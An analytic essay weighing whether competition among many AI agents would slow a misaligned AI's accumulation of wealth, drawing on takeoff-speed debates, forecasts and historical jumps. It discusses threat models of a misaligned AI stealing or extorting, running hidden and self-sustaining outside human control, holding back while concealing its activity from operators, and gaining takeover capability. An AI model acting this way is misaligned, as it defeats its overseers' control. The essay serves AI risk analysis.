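# Will markets be crowded with AI agents before the first dangerous misaligned system appears?

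## The competition argument and the order of events it assumes

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. A user might ask one to fix a bug in a program or book a trip, and it would search, write code, send messages and make payments as needed. A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues goals its developer and users did not intend. People who study AI risk have long worried about what such a system could do if it became rich, since it could buy computing power, services and human help.

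The competition argument is a reply to that worry. It holds that a misaligned AI could not grow rich quickly, because many comparable AI agents would compete away the profits it could earn. Nobody has to catch the misaligned system, or even know that it is misaligned. Its rivals hold it back simply by offering the same work for less. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. A misaligned AI needs resources, above all money and computing power, to pursue its ends.
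2. It gets them by selling work or by trading.
3. Rivals of comparable ability sell the same work and push its price down to roughly what an AI costs to run.
4. Those rivals are already in the market when the first dangerous misaligned system arrives. This is the timing premise.
5. So the misaligned system earns thin margins and grows slowly.

AI agents' need for resources is hard to dispute. In *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for AI agents, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call it the "resource constraint thesis", which holds that money and energy help an agent whatever its goal, and that it cannot run at all without compute (processing time on computer chips). They also expect competition to eliminate some agents. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, and predict that the badly governed ones would lose to rivals, run out of money and compute,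 and in effect die.

The step from needing resources to selling work is more doubtful, because an AI could steal instead. Some writers think it mostly would not. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett compares AIs with genetically engineered humans who come to surpass everyone else in intelligence and ability to deceive. He expects that such people "would largely try to work within existing institutions, rather than violently overthrow them", and he expects the same of AIs. The usual economic argument for this view is that conflict uses up resources and may fail, while a very able worker can earn a high wage and buy what it wants.

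That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the competition argument. High wages make lawful work attractive to a misaligned AI, but if competition from many rivals works as intended, it drives those wages down and makes theft look better by comparison. Anyone who holds both views has to explain why a poorly paid misaligned system would still obey the law. The most likely explanation is enforcement, which has little to do with prices.

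The claim that rivals drive prices towards cost is ordinary economics. As long as a job sells for far more than it costs to do, another owner of AI agents can gain by offering it for slightly less. Financial markets are a partial precedent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe high-frequency trading, in which programs compete for small profits from price differences by trading faster than people can react. They note that these programs are far simpler than advanced AI, and that the same conditions can lead programs to cooperate as well as compete. Sellers that cooperate can keep prices up.

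The timing premise is about dates, so no theory of prices can establish it. Barnett gives a historical reason for confidence in it. Technology has advanced and agents have grown more powerful, yet no single agent has ever gained control over all the others, and he expects that to continue once AI reaches general human ability. He mentions one plausible exception, humanity's dominance over other animals, though he doubts that humanity counts as a unified agent. Other animals were numerous and had existed for millions of years, but they could not check humans because their abilities were not comparable. The argument therefore needs more than the early arrival of many weak AI agents.

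### A worked example

How fast a misaligned system could grow its capital depends heavily on the price of its work, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a small software job sells for $100, because that is what human contractors charge, and an AI can do it with $5 of compute. A misaligned system with $1,000 can buy enough compute for 200 jobs and sell them for $20,000. If it spends all its revenue on more compute, its capital multiplies 20-fold each cycle. It has $400,000 after the second cycle and $8 million after the third, and it passes $1 billion in the fifth.

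In a crowded market the same job sells for $5.50. Each $5 of compute now brings back only 50 cents more than it cost, so capital grows by a tenth per cycle. After five cycles the $1,000 has become about $1,610, and the climb to $1 billion takes about 145 cycles. The general rule for this million-fold growth is:

number of cycles = log(1,000,000) ÷ log(price ÷ cost)

Prices between those two extremes give a less obvious result.

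| Price of the job | Growth of capital per cycle | Cycles from $1,000 to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20-fold | 5 |
| $50 | 10-fold | 6 |
| $20 | 4-fold | 10 |
| $10 | 2-fold | 20 |
| $6 | 1.2-fold | 76 |
| $5.50 | 1.1-fold | 145 |

A fall in price from $100 to $10 adds only 15 cycles, while a further fall of $4.50 adds another 125. Most people would say AI had transformed a market if it cut prices by 90 per cent, but a misaligned seller in that market would still double its money every cycle. The slow growth expected under the competition argument comes almost entirely when price is close to cost, so a partly crowded market gives little protection.

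The example also shows why the order of events matters. Suppose the crowd arrives only after the misaligned system has had four cycles at $100, and the price then drops at once to $5.50. Competition now slows the system's growth, but the system already holds $160 million and needs only about 20 more cycles to reach $1 billion.

These figures generously assume that the system reinvests everything, that compute never becomes scarcer or more expensive, and that demand is unlimited. The last assumption is plainly false. In its fifth cycle at $100, the system would have to sell 32 million software jobs, and no market for small software jobs would absorb them at the old price. Its own sales would drive the price down even without competitors, so a real system would grow more slowly than the example suggests or have to spread across many markets. The 145 cycles would take about twelve years if each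 lasted a month, but less than five months if each lasted a day. A return of 10 per cent a day would presumably attract still more sellers until the margin shrank further, but that again assumes that such sellers exist and can enter quickly.

A system that empties bank accounts, extorts companies or runs its programs on stolen compute does not sell anything, so falling prices do not reduce its income. Defences such as passwords, fraud checks, security staff and police do limit it. Widespread AI agents might strengthen those defences or help attackers, but that is a separate argument from the one about competition for profits.

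### What makes a market crowded

In a crowded market, many separately controlled agents of comparable ability compete until prices are close to the cost of running them. A market must therefore pass four tests to count as crowded: there must be many agents, their ability must be comparable to the misaligned system's, separate parties must control them, and they must be present in the market where the misaligned system sells.

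Predictions about AI agents often concern only their number. Arbel and colleagues expect millions of them across the economy very soon, and they cite Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who in 2025 predicted billions. These totals depend on what counts as one agent, which can be unclear. In Arbel and colleagues' opening hypothetical, a householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant spawns 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents to probe nearby access points. A court that had to decide which AI did the harm would have difficulty saying whether the story contains 18 assistants or one.

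For prices, the useful count is the number of sellers who set their terms independently. A million copies under one owner charge whatever suits that owner, and they have no reason to undercut each other, so together they amount to one competitor. Counting owners is therefore a sensible start, but it can mislead if agents act on goals of their own. Arbel and colleagues point out that a cluster of AIs may share identical goals or have competing ones, and that tracing each action to a responsible human does not settle which. Agents with different owners might then decline to compete. (Rivals that are all copies of one model raise a version of this problem even when their owners are strangers to each other.)

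Comparable ability matters because the price settles near an ordinary seller's costs, and a more capable seller may have lower costs. If the misaligned system in the crowded market can do the $5.50 job with $2.50 of compute where its rivals need $5, its capital multiplies 2.2-fold per cycle and reaches $1 billion in about 18 cycles instead of 145. The same number of competitors then slows its growth much less. Skill in bargaining could widen the gap. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which the more capable of two AI assistants tended to get the better deal for its user, and they expect access to the most capable agents to become a large advantage when agents negotiate far more often than people can.

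The last test is whether AI agents are present in the particular market. A misaligned system can choose where to sell, and it does best where rivals are fewest. So the competition that matters most is in the least crowded markets that are still large enough to make a seller rich, rather than the average across the economy. However, AI agents may move between markets much more easily than earlier machines did. Tomašev and colleagues describe them as a possible "flexible" form of capital, able to automate many kinds of mental work across industries, whereas most past inventions raised productivity in only one or a few narrow fields. If an owner can switch an agent from bookkeeping to legal research in an afternoon, a high price in any one market will not last long. But the need for customers' trust, licences and access to private data will often slow the move.

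Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish agent markets by how "permeable" they are, meaning how much events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. A sealed test market could contain a huge number of agents trading only with each other without lowering any prices outside it. Tomašev and colleagues think the present course leads towards a large and highly permeable agent economy, which is the kind the competition argument requires.

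General use of AI in offices fails these tests, however common it becomes. When an employee drafts a letter with a chatbot, a person still prompts it and checks the result, so the number of letters depends on human hours. Nobody has entered the market to sell letters at the price of compute. A company that hands whole tasks to an agent comes closer, because it may stop buying that work from outsiders, and the drop in demand pushes prices down even though the agent sells nothing. So agents inside firms can count towards a crowd when they replace work that the firm would otherwise have bought.

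Agents that buy on a user's behalf have a different effect. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two personal assistants bidding against each other to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. Their bidding raises the price the seller can charge. A count of AI agents in the travel market would include both assistants, but neither would hinder a misaligned system that rents out rooms.

### Three levels of danger

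The phrase "first dangerous misaligned system" leaves open how dangerous. Three levels are worth keeping apart:

- Unauthorised harmful action: the system harms outsiders against instructions, but people can still stop it.
- Self-sustaining operation: the system can pay for and maintain its own operation outside human control.
- Takeover capability: the system could overpower the institutions and other AIs that exist at the time.

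*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a related distinction between attempting to take over the world and making more moderate bids for power. The essay also points out that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to seek power faces a much more complicated choice.

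Of the three levels, the competition argument is strongest for the middle one, a system that can keep itself running and needs money to gain more power. Unauthorised harmful action doesn't require wealth. An agent that breaks into a company's servers in the middle of a task does the same damage whatever the market price of software work. A system with takeover capability can already overpower everyone else, so it doesn't need to earn money to gain power.

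Even in a crowded market, competition limits a system's growth more than its survival. At $5.50 a job, a system that spends $5 on each job still covers its costs, which is all it needs to sustain itself. But a system in hiding probably has expenses that honest rivals avoid. It may have to pay people to hold accounts in their names, or keep moving between servers. If concealment adds $1 to each job, the system loses 50 cents every time and eventually runs out of money. At $100 a job, the extra dollar would hardly matter. So a very crowded market might bankrupt a fugitive AI, which is a better result than the competition argument usually claims, but only if prices have already fallen that far when the system escapes.

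The timing premise can thus be true for one danger level and market and false for another. Suppose, for illustration, that AI agents first become commercially useful in year 0, and that they crowd the market for small software jobs in year 3 and the market for managing building projects in year 12. Suppose also that unauthorised harmful action first occurs in year 1, self-sustaining operation in year 5 and takeover capability in year 10. Agents would then crowd the software market after the first unauthorised harmful action but before self-sustaining operation and takeover capability. They would crowd the building management market after all three. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the crowd will come first, and both be right about this history, because they have different markets or danger levels in mind.

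### The capability window and the adoption lag

Two lengths of time determine whether a market is crowded with AI agents before a dangerous system appears. The adoption lag is the time between agents becoming able to do a kind of work profitably and their being common in that market. The capability window is the time between agents becoming commercially useful and a system reaching a stated danger level. If both periods start together, the market is crowded first only if the capability window is longer than the adoption lag. With a four-year window, agents crowd the market two years before the dangerous system appears if the lag is two years, and two years after it appears if the lag is six.

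A long window is necessary but may not be enough. Agents could become common in a market while one company controls nearly all of them, or while they remain far weaker than the newest system. Agents from the start of the window will also be little help at its end unless their owners have replaced them with better ones. If progress is continuous, with each system only a little better than the best one before it, slightly old agents may still be close rivals to the newest system, but they will not be after a discontinuous jump.

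People who disagree about AI takeover often disagree about how long human-level AIs will exist before much more capable ones. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of AI takeover published on the forum LessWrong, objects that the case for takeover becomes much more complicated if AIs about as good as humans at broad skills, such as software engineering and computer security, exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones. The commenter argues that the superhuman systems would then enter a world crucially different from today's because it would already contain the human-level ones. This is close to the competition argument's premise about timing, but applied to society as a whole instead of a single market.

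The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, points to fields where AI stayed at the level of top professionals only briefly or not at all. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professional players of the board game Go to never losing one against the best. The program AlphaGo Zero, which learned without records of human games, went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human player in three days.

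The three-day figure is less informative than it looks because it measures one training run, and an earlier program had already beaten leading professionals. The one-year figure is more relevant because it describes the field's progress, but it covers only progress around the top of human ability. The capability window opens earlier, when an agent first earns more than it costs, and in most trades that happens well below champion level. Still, rapid progress at the top would leave owners little time to replace their agents with ones that could compete against the newest system.

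Faster AI progress may shorten both the time until the first dangerous misaligned system appears and the time firms take to adopt agents. More capable agents need less supervision and less reorganisation of a company's work, so firms may adopt them sooner. Faster progress makes the misaligned system more likely to come before a crowded market only if it shortens the first period more than the second.

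## What theories of AI progress say about the order

Researchers have argued for almost two decades about how AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition they call takeoff. The dispute bears on whether AI agents will crowd markets before a dangerous misaligned system exists, but its terms mislead newcomers. A "slow takeoff" can take only a few years, and it can begin earlier than a "fast" one. In the comments on *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a post about AI models that spend longer reasoning, one reader complains that people have always confused slow takeoff with powerful AI being far off. Another notes that continuous progress doesn't imply a long gap between human-level and very superhuman AI.

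Much of the confusion comes from merging three questions: whether capability grows continuously, how fast it grows, and whether its economic effects keep pace. Suppose a company releases a model every week that is 5 per cent better than the last. Its progress is continuous by any ordinary standard, yet after a year its newest model is more than 12 times as good as its first. The economic effect that year depends on how quickly customers can install the models and find work for them. A hospital that needs two years to approve new software would not yet be using any of them.

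Even if AI progresses without sudden jumps, the speed of progress matters to the competition argument because it determines how far behind a rival falls by using a model that is a few months old. A theorist can therefore expect smooth progress and still expect the first dangerous misaligned system to appear before markets are crowded with AI agents.

### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

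In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI first. The weaker version would still be very valuable, so people would use it, and it would bring growth and military capabilities almost as great as its successor's. The extremely powerful AI would then arrive in a world that its predecessors had already transformed.

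Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers try to make AI as useful as they can and have to trade qualities such as generality and speed against each other. With many people searching for improvements, somebody would already have taken any large and easy gain, so the best available combinations of these qualities should improve a little at a time.

If he is right, agents nearly as capable as the misaligned system would exist and firms would already be using them, which is much of what the competition argument requires. His reasoning is less informative about who would own those agents. The slightly worse version of a company's newest model is often that company's previous model, and a company has little reason to undercut itself.

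The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect many owners of AI systems. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, he predicted that the AI revolution would resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the dispute, describes his view that many people invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention becomes a starting point for others, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways. On this view, a good idea usually gives a team only a modest lead, and others copy it or find their own before that team can dominate.

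Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in dozens of essays whether one team would make the decisive advance in AI. Hanson, who doubted it, expected the first human-level AIs to be human brains copied onto computers. Machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying, which weakens his forecast of how AI would be built more than his doubt that one team would pull ahead. If several companies keep building similar models, a misaligned system from one of them will face rivals from the others.

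Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual progress, allows much less time than Hanson. He expects a gap of years, rather than months or decades, between AI that could raise world growth to about 50 per cent a year and AI that could raise it to 100 per cent. He also puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### A predecessor that changes little

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in a published chat. Yudkowsky mostly accepts that a weaker predecessor will exist, but he rejects the inference that a similar design will have a similar effect on the world. He notes that an hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, they had a reactor that fell just short, and that earlier nuclear experiments had yielded little net power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent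 slower. A year before Bitcoin, no one had launched a cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Testing and approval can limit how much faster AI makes things available. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost nothing if those steps take up nearly all the time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Yudkowsky thinks self-driving cars may still not be on general sale when AI causes a global catastrophe, because the cars need government approval and an AI could cause a catastrophe without it. A misaligned AI could add to the delay by holding back. If it can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators, it has reason to wait, whereas an AI that can hide everything has reason to act. The two AIs could be technically very similar and appear only a few hours apart.

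Yudkowsky offers such scenarios as possibilities that nobody has ruled out. This shows a gap in Christiano's reasoning but doesn't make the scenarios likely. Whether AI resembles a reactor also depends on the kind of work. An agent that completes eight in ten small software jobs is worth somewhat less than one that completes nine, but clients will pay for both, so weaker predecessors affect that market. An agent that designs a safe bridge eight times in ten is worth very little unless an engineer checks every design. AI agents might therefore become common early in software but only late in bridge design, even if their ability grew smoothly.

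Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their debate on chimpanzees. Chimps have brains much like ours, yet only humans build power stations and spacecraft, and Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in design can produce a much wider range of abilities. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for technological ability, so large, easy gains went unused until evolution happened upon them. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, he argues, so they should pick up such gains as they appear. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before noticing that it has no sales department. Adding one would raise sales from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had overlooked something that a profit-seeking firm wouldn't.

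The same essay draws a deliberately forced analogy between evolution and AI research. The step from chimps to humans took about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, and the same fraction of the history of AI research since 1955 is about one year. A year would leave firms little time to adopt anything. But the essay calls it doubtful that the two histories run at the same rate and concludes, like Christiano, that the analogy deserves little weight.

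Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree more directly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. Yudkowsky expects very rapid gains, since AI systems can examine their own code and run experiments on copies of themselves in ways that humans never could. Christiano answers that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Even if he is right and every step is small, all the steps could happen inside one company, with each model helping to build the next and none of them going on sale. Other firms would then have only the model from before the process began, and the slightly worse AI that Christiano predicts would exist but not compete with anyone.

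### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano has expressed his view as a prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than any on record. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short piece on economic history, lists how long each doubling has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, the one that ended in 1765 took 200, and the fastest, which ended in 1975, took 15.

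Growth has usually sped up in stages, as Christiano's prediction requires. In work for the research group AI Impacts, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for exceptions. One possible exception is the beginning of agriculture around 9000 BC, though records from that time are sparse. The centuries after 1300 are nearly an exception. World output doubled within 300 years and had not doubled in the previous 1,200, but it had doubled during a slightly earlier 1,200-year period.

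Smooth AI progress can still fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that the part of the economy that AI drives could grow steadily for years while remaining too small to matter, then overtake everything else just as AI becomes transformative. A reply to the post estimates how fast AI output would have to grow for the test to fail. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Output first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100 per cent of human output to 300 per cent, because the total then rises from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, AI goes from about 1 per cent of human output to 100 per cent. This almost doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the prediction comes true.

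If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 12.5 per cent of human output, and growth over the previous four years looks almost normal. The table shows growth in world output in both cases, with human output held constant for simplicity.

| Year | Growth if AI output triples yearly | Growth if AI output rises tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth year before the doubling | 2% | 0% |
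| Third year before | 7% | 0.1% |
| Second year before | 20% | 1% |
| Year before | 50% | 11% |
| Year of the doubling | 100% | 100% |

AI output grows by a constant factor each year in both columns, so neither contains a jump. With tenfold growth, there is one unusual year before the year in which world output doubles. A firm that needs two years to adopt agents would still be preparing when that happened. The reply puts the dividing line at roughly threefold growth per year.

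Nothing in the output figures to 2026 resembles a four-year doubling. World output has recently taken about 25 years to double, growing at a little under 3 per cent a year. But the test compares two events that have not happened yet, and its four-year interval could already have begun, since growth of 3, 10, 25 and 45 per cent in successive years would double output. Slow growth at the start is therefore compatible with Christiano's prediction, though if explosive growth arrives before 2030, there is very little time left for the prediction to come true.

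### When output lags behind capability

Kokotajlo thinks we should watch for the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, rather than for a rise in economic output. Each event would follow, after some delay, from AI gaining certain abilities. Anyone who expects the two to happen together has to show that the abilities behind them are closely related and that the delays are similar. Kokotajlo sees little reason to believe either, and he suspects that the point of no return will come first.

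Cost is one reason a dangerous system could appear before markets are crowded with AI agents. To speed up the world economy, AI has to do a large share of the work people do now, for less than they charge. An AI that guides a political faction from behind the scenes could cost a million dollars a day and still be worth the money to the faction. New abilities also tend to appear first in expensive systems and get cheaper later. If the price of an ability fell by 90 per cent a year, one that started at 100 times what ordinary buyers could pay would take two years to reach them, and its developer could use it in the meantime.

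Other delays affect the economy more than they affect a bid for power. Companies have to design new products, build factories, and displace established firms that have already paid for their factories, while a takeover might need only persuasion or a short war. Rival powers could also keep their best AI to themselves, in which case most of it would never reach a market.

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent for gaining power before economic growth accelerates. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't clearly pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on one analogy, and he takes seriously an objection Christiano raised to this one.

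Christiano still expects output to accelerate before the point of no return. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano argues that AI products will take far less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies will be able to deploy each generation in the months or years before a much better one appears. The dispute is therefore about how much AI shortens the time it takes companies to adopt it. An agent that works through an ordinary web browser can start on the day a firm buys it, but one that needs a new factory has to wait until the factory is built.

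Output is also a poor guide to crowding because agents can fill some markets while AI's share of world output is still small, which helps the competition argument. When AI output triples yearly in the table, then four years before the doubling, AI produces only about 1 per cent as much as people do. One per cent of world output is still more than a trillion dollars, enough to fill several markets with agents. The effects of competition can also be hard to see in output figures, since cutting the price of a job from $100 to $5.50 reduces the recorded value of each sale. Ordinary growth figures make it very unlikely that AI has crowded the whole economy, but they are almost no evidence about whether it has crowded the market for small software jobs.

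Some commenters in later online discussions think events are going against Christiano. One observes that developers are scaling up AI much faster than AI is producing economic value, and expects the gap to widen once AI automates AI research. This commenter would bet at two to one that Christiano's main predictions will prove false, but admits that progress so far has been smoother than expected. Another believes that superintelligence is only a few years away, which leaves weaker systems little time to double the economy. Both commenters rely mostly on what they expect to happen next. In both Christiano's story and Yudkowsky's, AI has a large effect on total output only near the end, so the lack of an effect now is little evidence for one over the other.

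*The first type of transformative AI?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a silent intelligence explosion, in which AI barely changes the world until extremely advanced agents exist. It lists the beliefs that would justify planning mainly for this path, including that progress will be too fast or too sudden for other important technologies to develop and spread first. Forethought argues against planning only for this path, but if it did come about, almost no market would be crowded with AI agents before the first dangerous misaligned system appeared.

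*AI as Normal Technology* implies the opposite order. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the paper, the paper argues that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because developers need experience from real use. The timing premise would then be close to guaranteed, since no developer could reach the dangerous system without first spreading its predecessors through the economy. The argument is weakest for computer programming, because developers can generate programming tasks and check the answers in the laboratory. Some people think that an AI with superhuman programming skill would also have the general abilities to advance quickly in other areas with little feedback.

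Slow adoption is much easier to defend than slow capability growth. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* notes the well-known pattern that less productive sectors become a larger share of an economy over time. Many of these sectors, such as higher education, are governmental or government-subsidised, and their institutions would use AI late and badly. That would hold down measured growth without slowing AI laboratories, so slow adoption by itself makes it less likely that markets will be crowded with agents before the first dangerous misaligned system appears. It would still offer some protection, because a misaligned system would also struggle to sell to customers who take years to approve a supplier.

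### Davidson's compute-based model

Tom Davidson tried to replace such arguments with estimates. His draft *Takeoff speeds report*, written in 2023 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. A task counts only if AI is good enough to do it and people can run enough copies to replace everyone who does it now.

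In his model, AI improves without sudden jumps. Spending on research yields better chips and algorithms, and companies devote more chips to their largest training runs. Together these raise "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, including research tasks, which speeds up the next round of improvements.

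Davidson's best guess was that training AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do a fifth of them. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during the transition and thought it could grow a hundredfold a year. A 10,000-fold increase would take almost six years at the lower rate and two at the higher one. The transition can therefore be short even though progress in the model is continuous.

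The table below gives his personal probabilities, assuming that AI reaches the 100 per cent mark by 2100. The middle column covers the time from when AI can do 20 per cent of AI research to when it can do all of it. The last column covers the whole economy, if training an AI for every cognitive task needs about 100,000 times less computing power than he thought most likely.

| Length of the transition | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, easier training |
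|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The transition looks shorter for the whole economy because Davidson expected AI to take over AI research first. By the time AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, it would be doing more than a fifth of the research and speeding up progress. He thought automating 20 per cent of research tasks would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40 per cent about 1.8 times as fast. The effect grows as AI takes over more tasks, and in his simulations it shortened the whole transition by a factor of about 2.5.

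He puts research first because a laboratory gains directly when its own models speed up its work, and it can start using them without waiting for a customer. A company's research is also less regulated than medicine or transport. A company might even prefer to use its best AI to build a better one instead of selling it. The AI it used internally would then be more capable than any agent for sale.

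Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. He thought people would take about ten years to go from using AI for 20 per cent of tasks to more than 95 per cent, provided the AI was aligned. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, and adoption would also be slowed by workers and organisations resisting replacement and by people's caution about handing decisions to machines. If both periods started together, AI able to do every cognitive task would arrive about seven years before firms had finished adopting it. Agents would crowd the markets quickest to adopt them during those three years, and the slowest well afterwards.

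Another of Davidson's estimates favours the competition argument. He gave only a 15 per cent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it became able to disempower humanity. Adding that much would take automating only about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks, and he thought AI would be able to do more than 60 per cent, and probably more than 85 per cent, before it became that dangerous. So he expected a substantial but incomplete AI economy before AI was able to take over. But the $3 trillion could go to a handful of companies with little reason to cut prices. AI could also become able to sustain its own operation earlier, since that requires less ability than takeover.

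Davidson's model is now three years old, and he described its probabilities as in flux and not robust. He judged that the AI of the time could not readily automate even 1 per cent of tasks, and he thought it unlikely that developers would build AI for all cognitive tasks by 2030. The model's structure has held up better than its individual numbers. Assuming easier training raises the chance of a transition within a year from 25 to 40 per cent without adding any jump in capability, so the timing premise can fail even if progress is smooth.

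### Two forecasts from 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, expects fast progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a firm that took two years to bring in an agent and kept the model it first chose would fall five or six doublings behind the frontier. The group also forecasts when what it calls an Automated Coder will arrive. Its definition includes cost, so a system that could replace programmers only at enormous expense would not qualify. Under this forecast, agents could well crowd programming before AI becomes able to take over, because the work is digital and firms can switch models quickly. Markets that take several years to adopt agents would probably not fill until after AI has that ability.

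The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong records of prediction ("superforecasters"), reports slower forecasts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. To meet the institute's definition, AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AI can't become capable of takeover before it meets that standard, firms have more than 20 years to adopt agents, and markets would be crowded with them first even where adoption is slow.

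But takeover may not have to wait until AI masters every occupation. A system could be dangerous while still worse than a good professional at many jobs, and it could master programming and deception much earlier than the rest. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Its survey supports the timing premise for a system that needs broad human-level skill, but gives much less support for self-sustaining operation, which might need only some paying work and enough technical skill to stay running.

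### Humans with AI tools as a moving standard

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that a future AI agent will have to outdo people who use the other AI of its time, so it is wrong to compare it with an unaided human or with today's society, as discussions of takeover often do. An AI that could break into any company's network today might fail against a security team that already uses AI to find and repair the same weaknesses. Those tools need not be agents with goals of their own, so people can become harder to outdo even if firms are slow to hand over whole tasks to AI.

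An exchange under a published reply to Grace extends the point to takeover capability. Takeover gets harder as the world gains AI, so a system that could have overpowered the institutions of 2020 might not be able to overpower those of 2030. This broadens the competition argument beyond prices, because banks, police forces and software companies can use AI to resist a misaligned system without competing with it for sales.

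Fast progress limits how much comfort this gives, as the exchange also recognises, because the world's defences depend on the AI that people have actually put to use. Suppose the useful ability of the best system doubles every *d* months and defenders run models that are *L* months old. The best system is then ahead of theirs by a factor of

2^(L ÷ d)

If the defenders' AI is a year behind the best system and ability doubles every year, the best system is twice as capable as theirs. If the doubling time falls to four months and the delay stays the same, the best system is eight times as capable. The defenders are then in a worse position, even though their own AI is improving faster than before. To keep the gap at a factor of two, they would have to cut their delay to four months.

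## The historical record of sudden advances and slow adoption

Past technologies give some idea of how often a capability leaps ahead of its earlier trend and how long people take to adopt a working invention. A leap would shorten the capability window and slow uptake would lengthen the adoption lag, so either could mean that a dangerous misaligned system appears before markets are crowded with AI agents.

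### Jumps measured in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for such leaps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google for pictures of steep graphs. They then looked for historical data on a specific measure, such as the pounds of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

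They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the advance came 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent) contained at least one.

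Nuclear weapons caused one of the biggest sudden advances. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) describes how explosives improved over about a thousand years from half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, which put them roughly 7,000 years ahead of the trend.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about 350 years ahead of the previous trend in crossing speeds. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for some eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already go about as fast as a record-breaking liner, but early planes could fly only hundreds of feet. Their speed and range both improved over the next 16 years, but this didn't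 affect the Atlantic record until they could fly the width of the ocean. The record then reflected all the gains in speed at once, although aeroplanes themselves had not suddenly become faster.

An AI agent could cross a threshold in the same way. To sustain itself outside human control, it would have to earn money, pay for computing power and avoid detection, and failing at any one of these might stop it. The combined ability could therefore appear abruptly even if each skill improved gradually. But the flight shows that a jump above the trend does not always give anyone a lead over rivals. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the crossing, and several teams were preparing to fly when Alcock and Brown succeeded. By contrast, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945.

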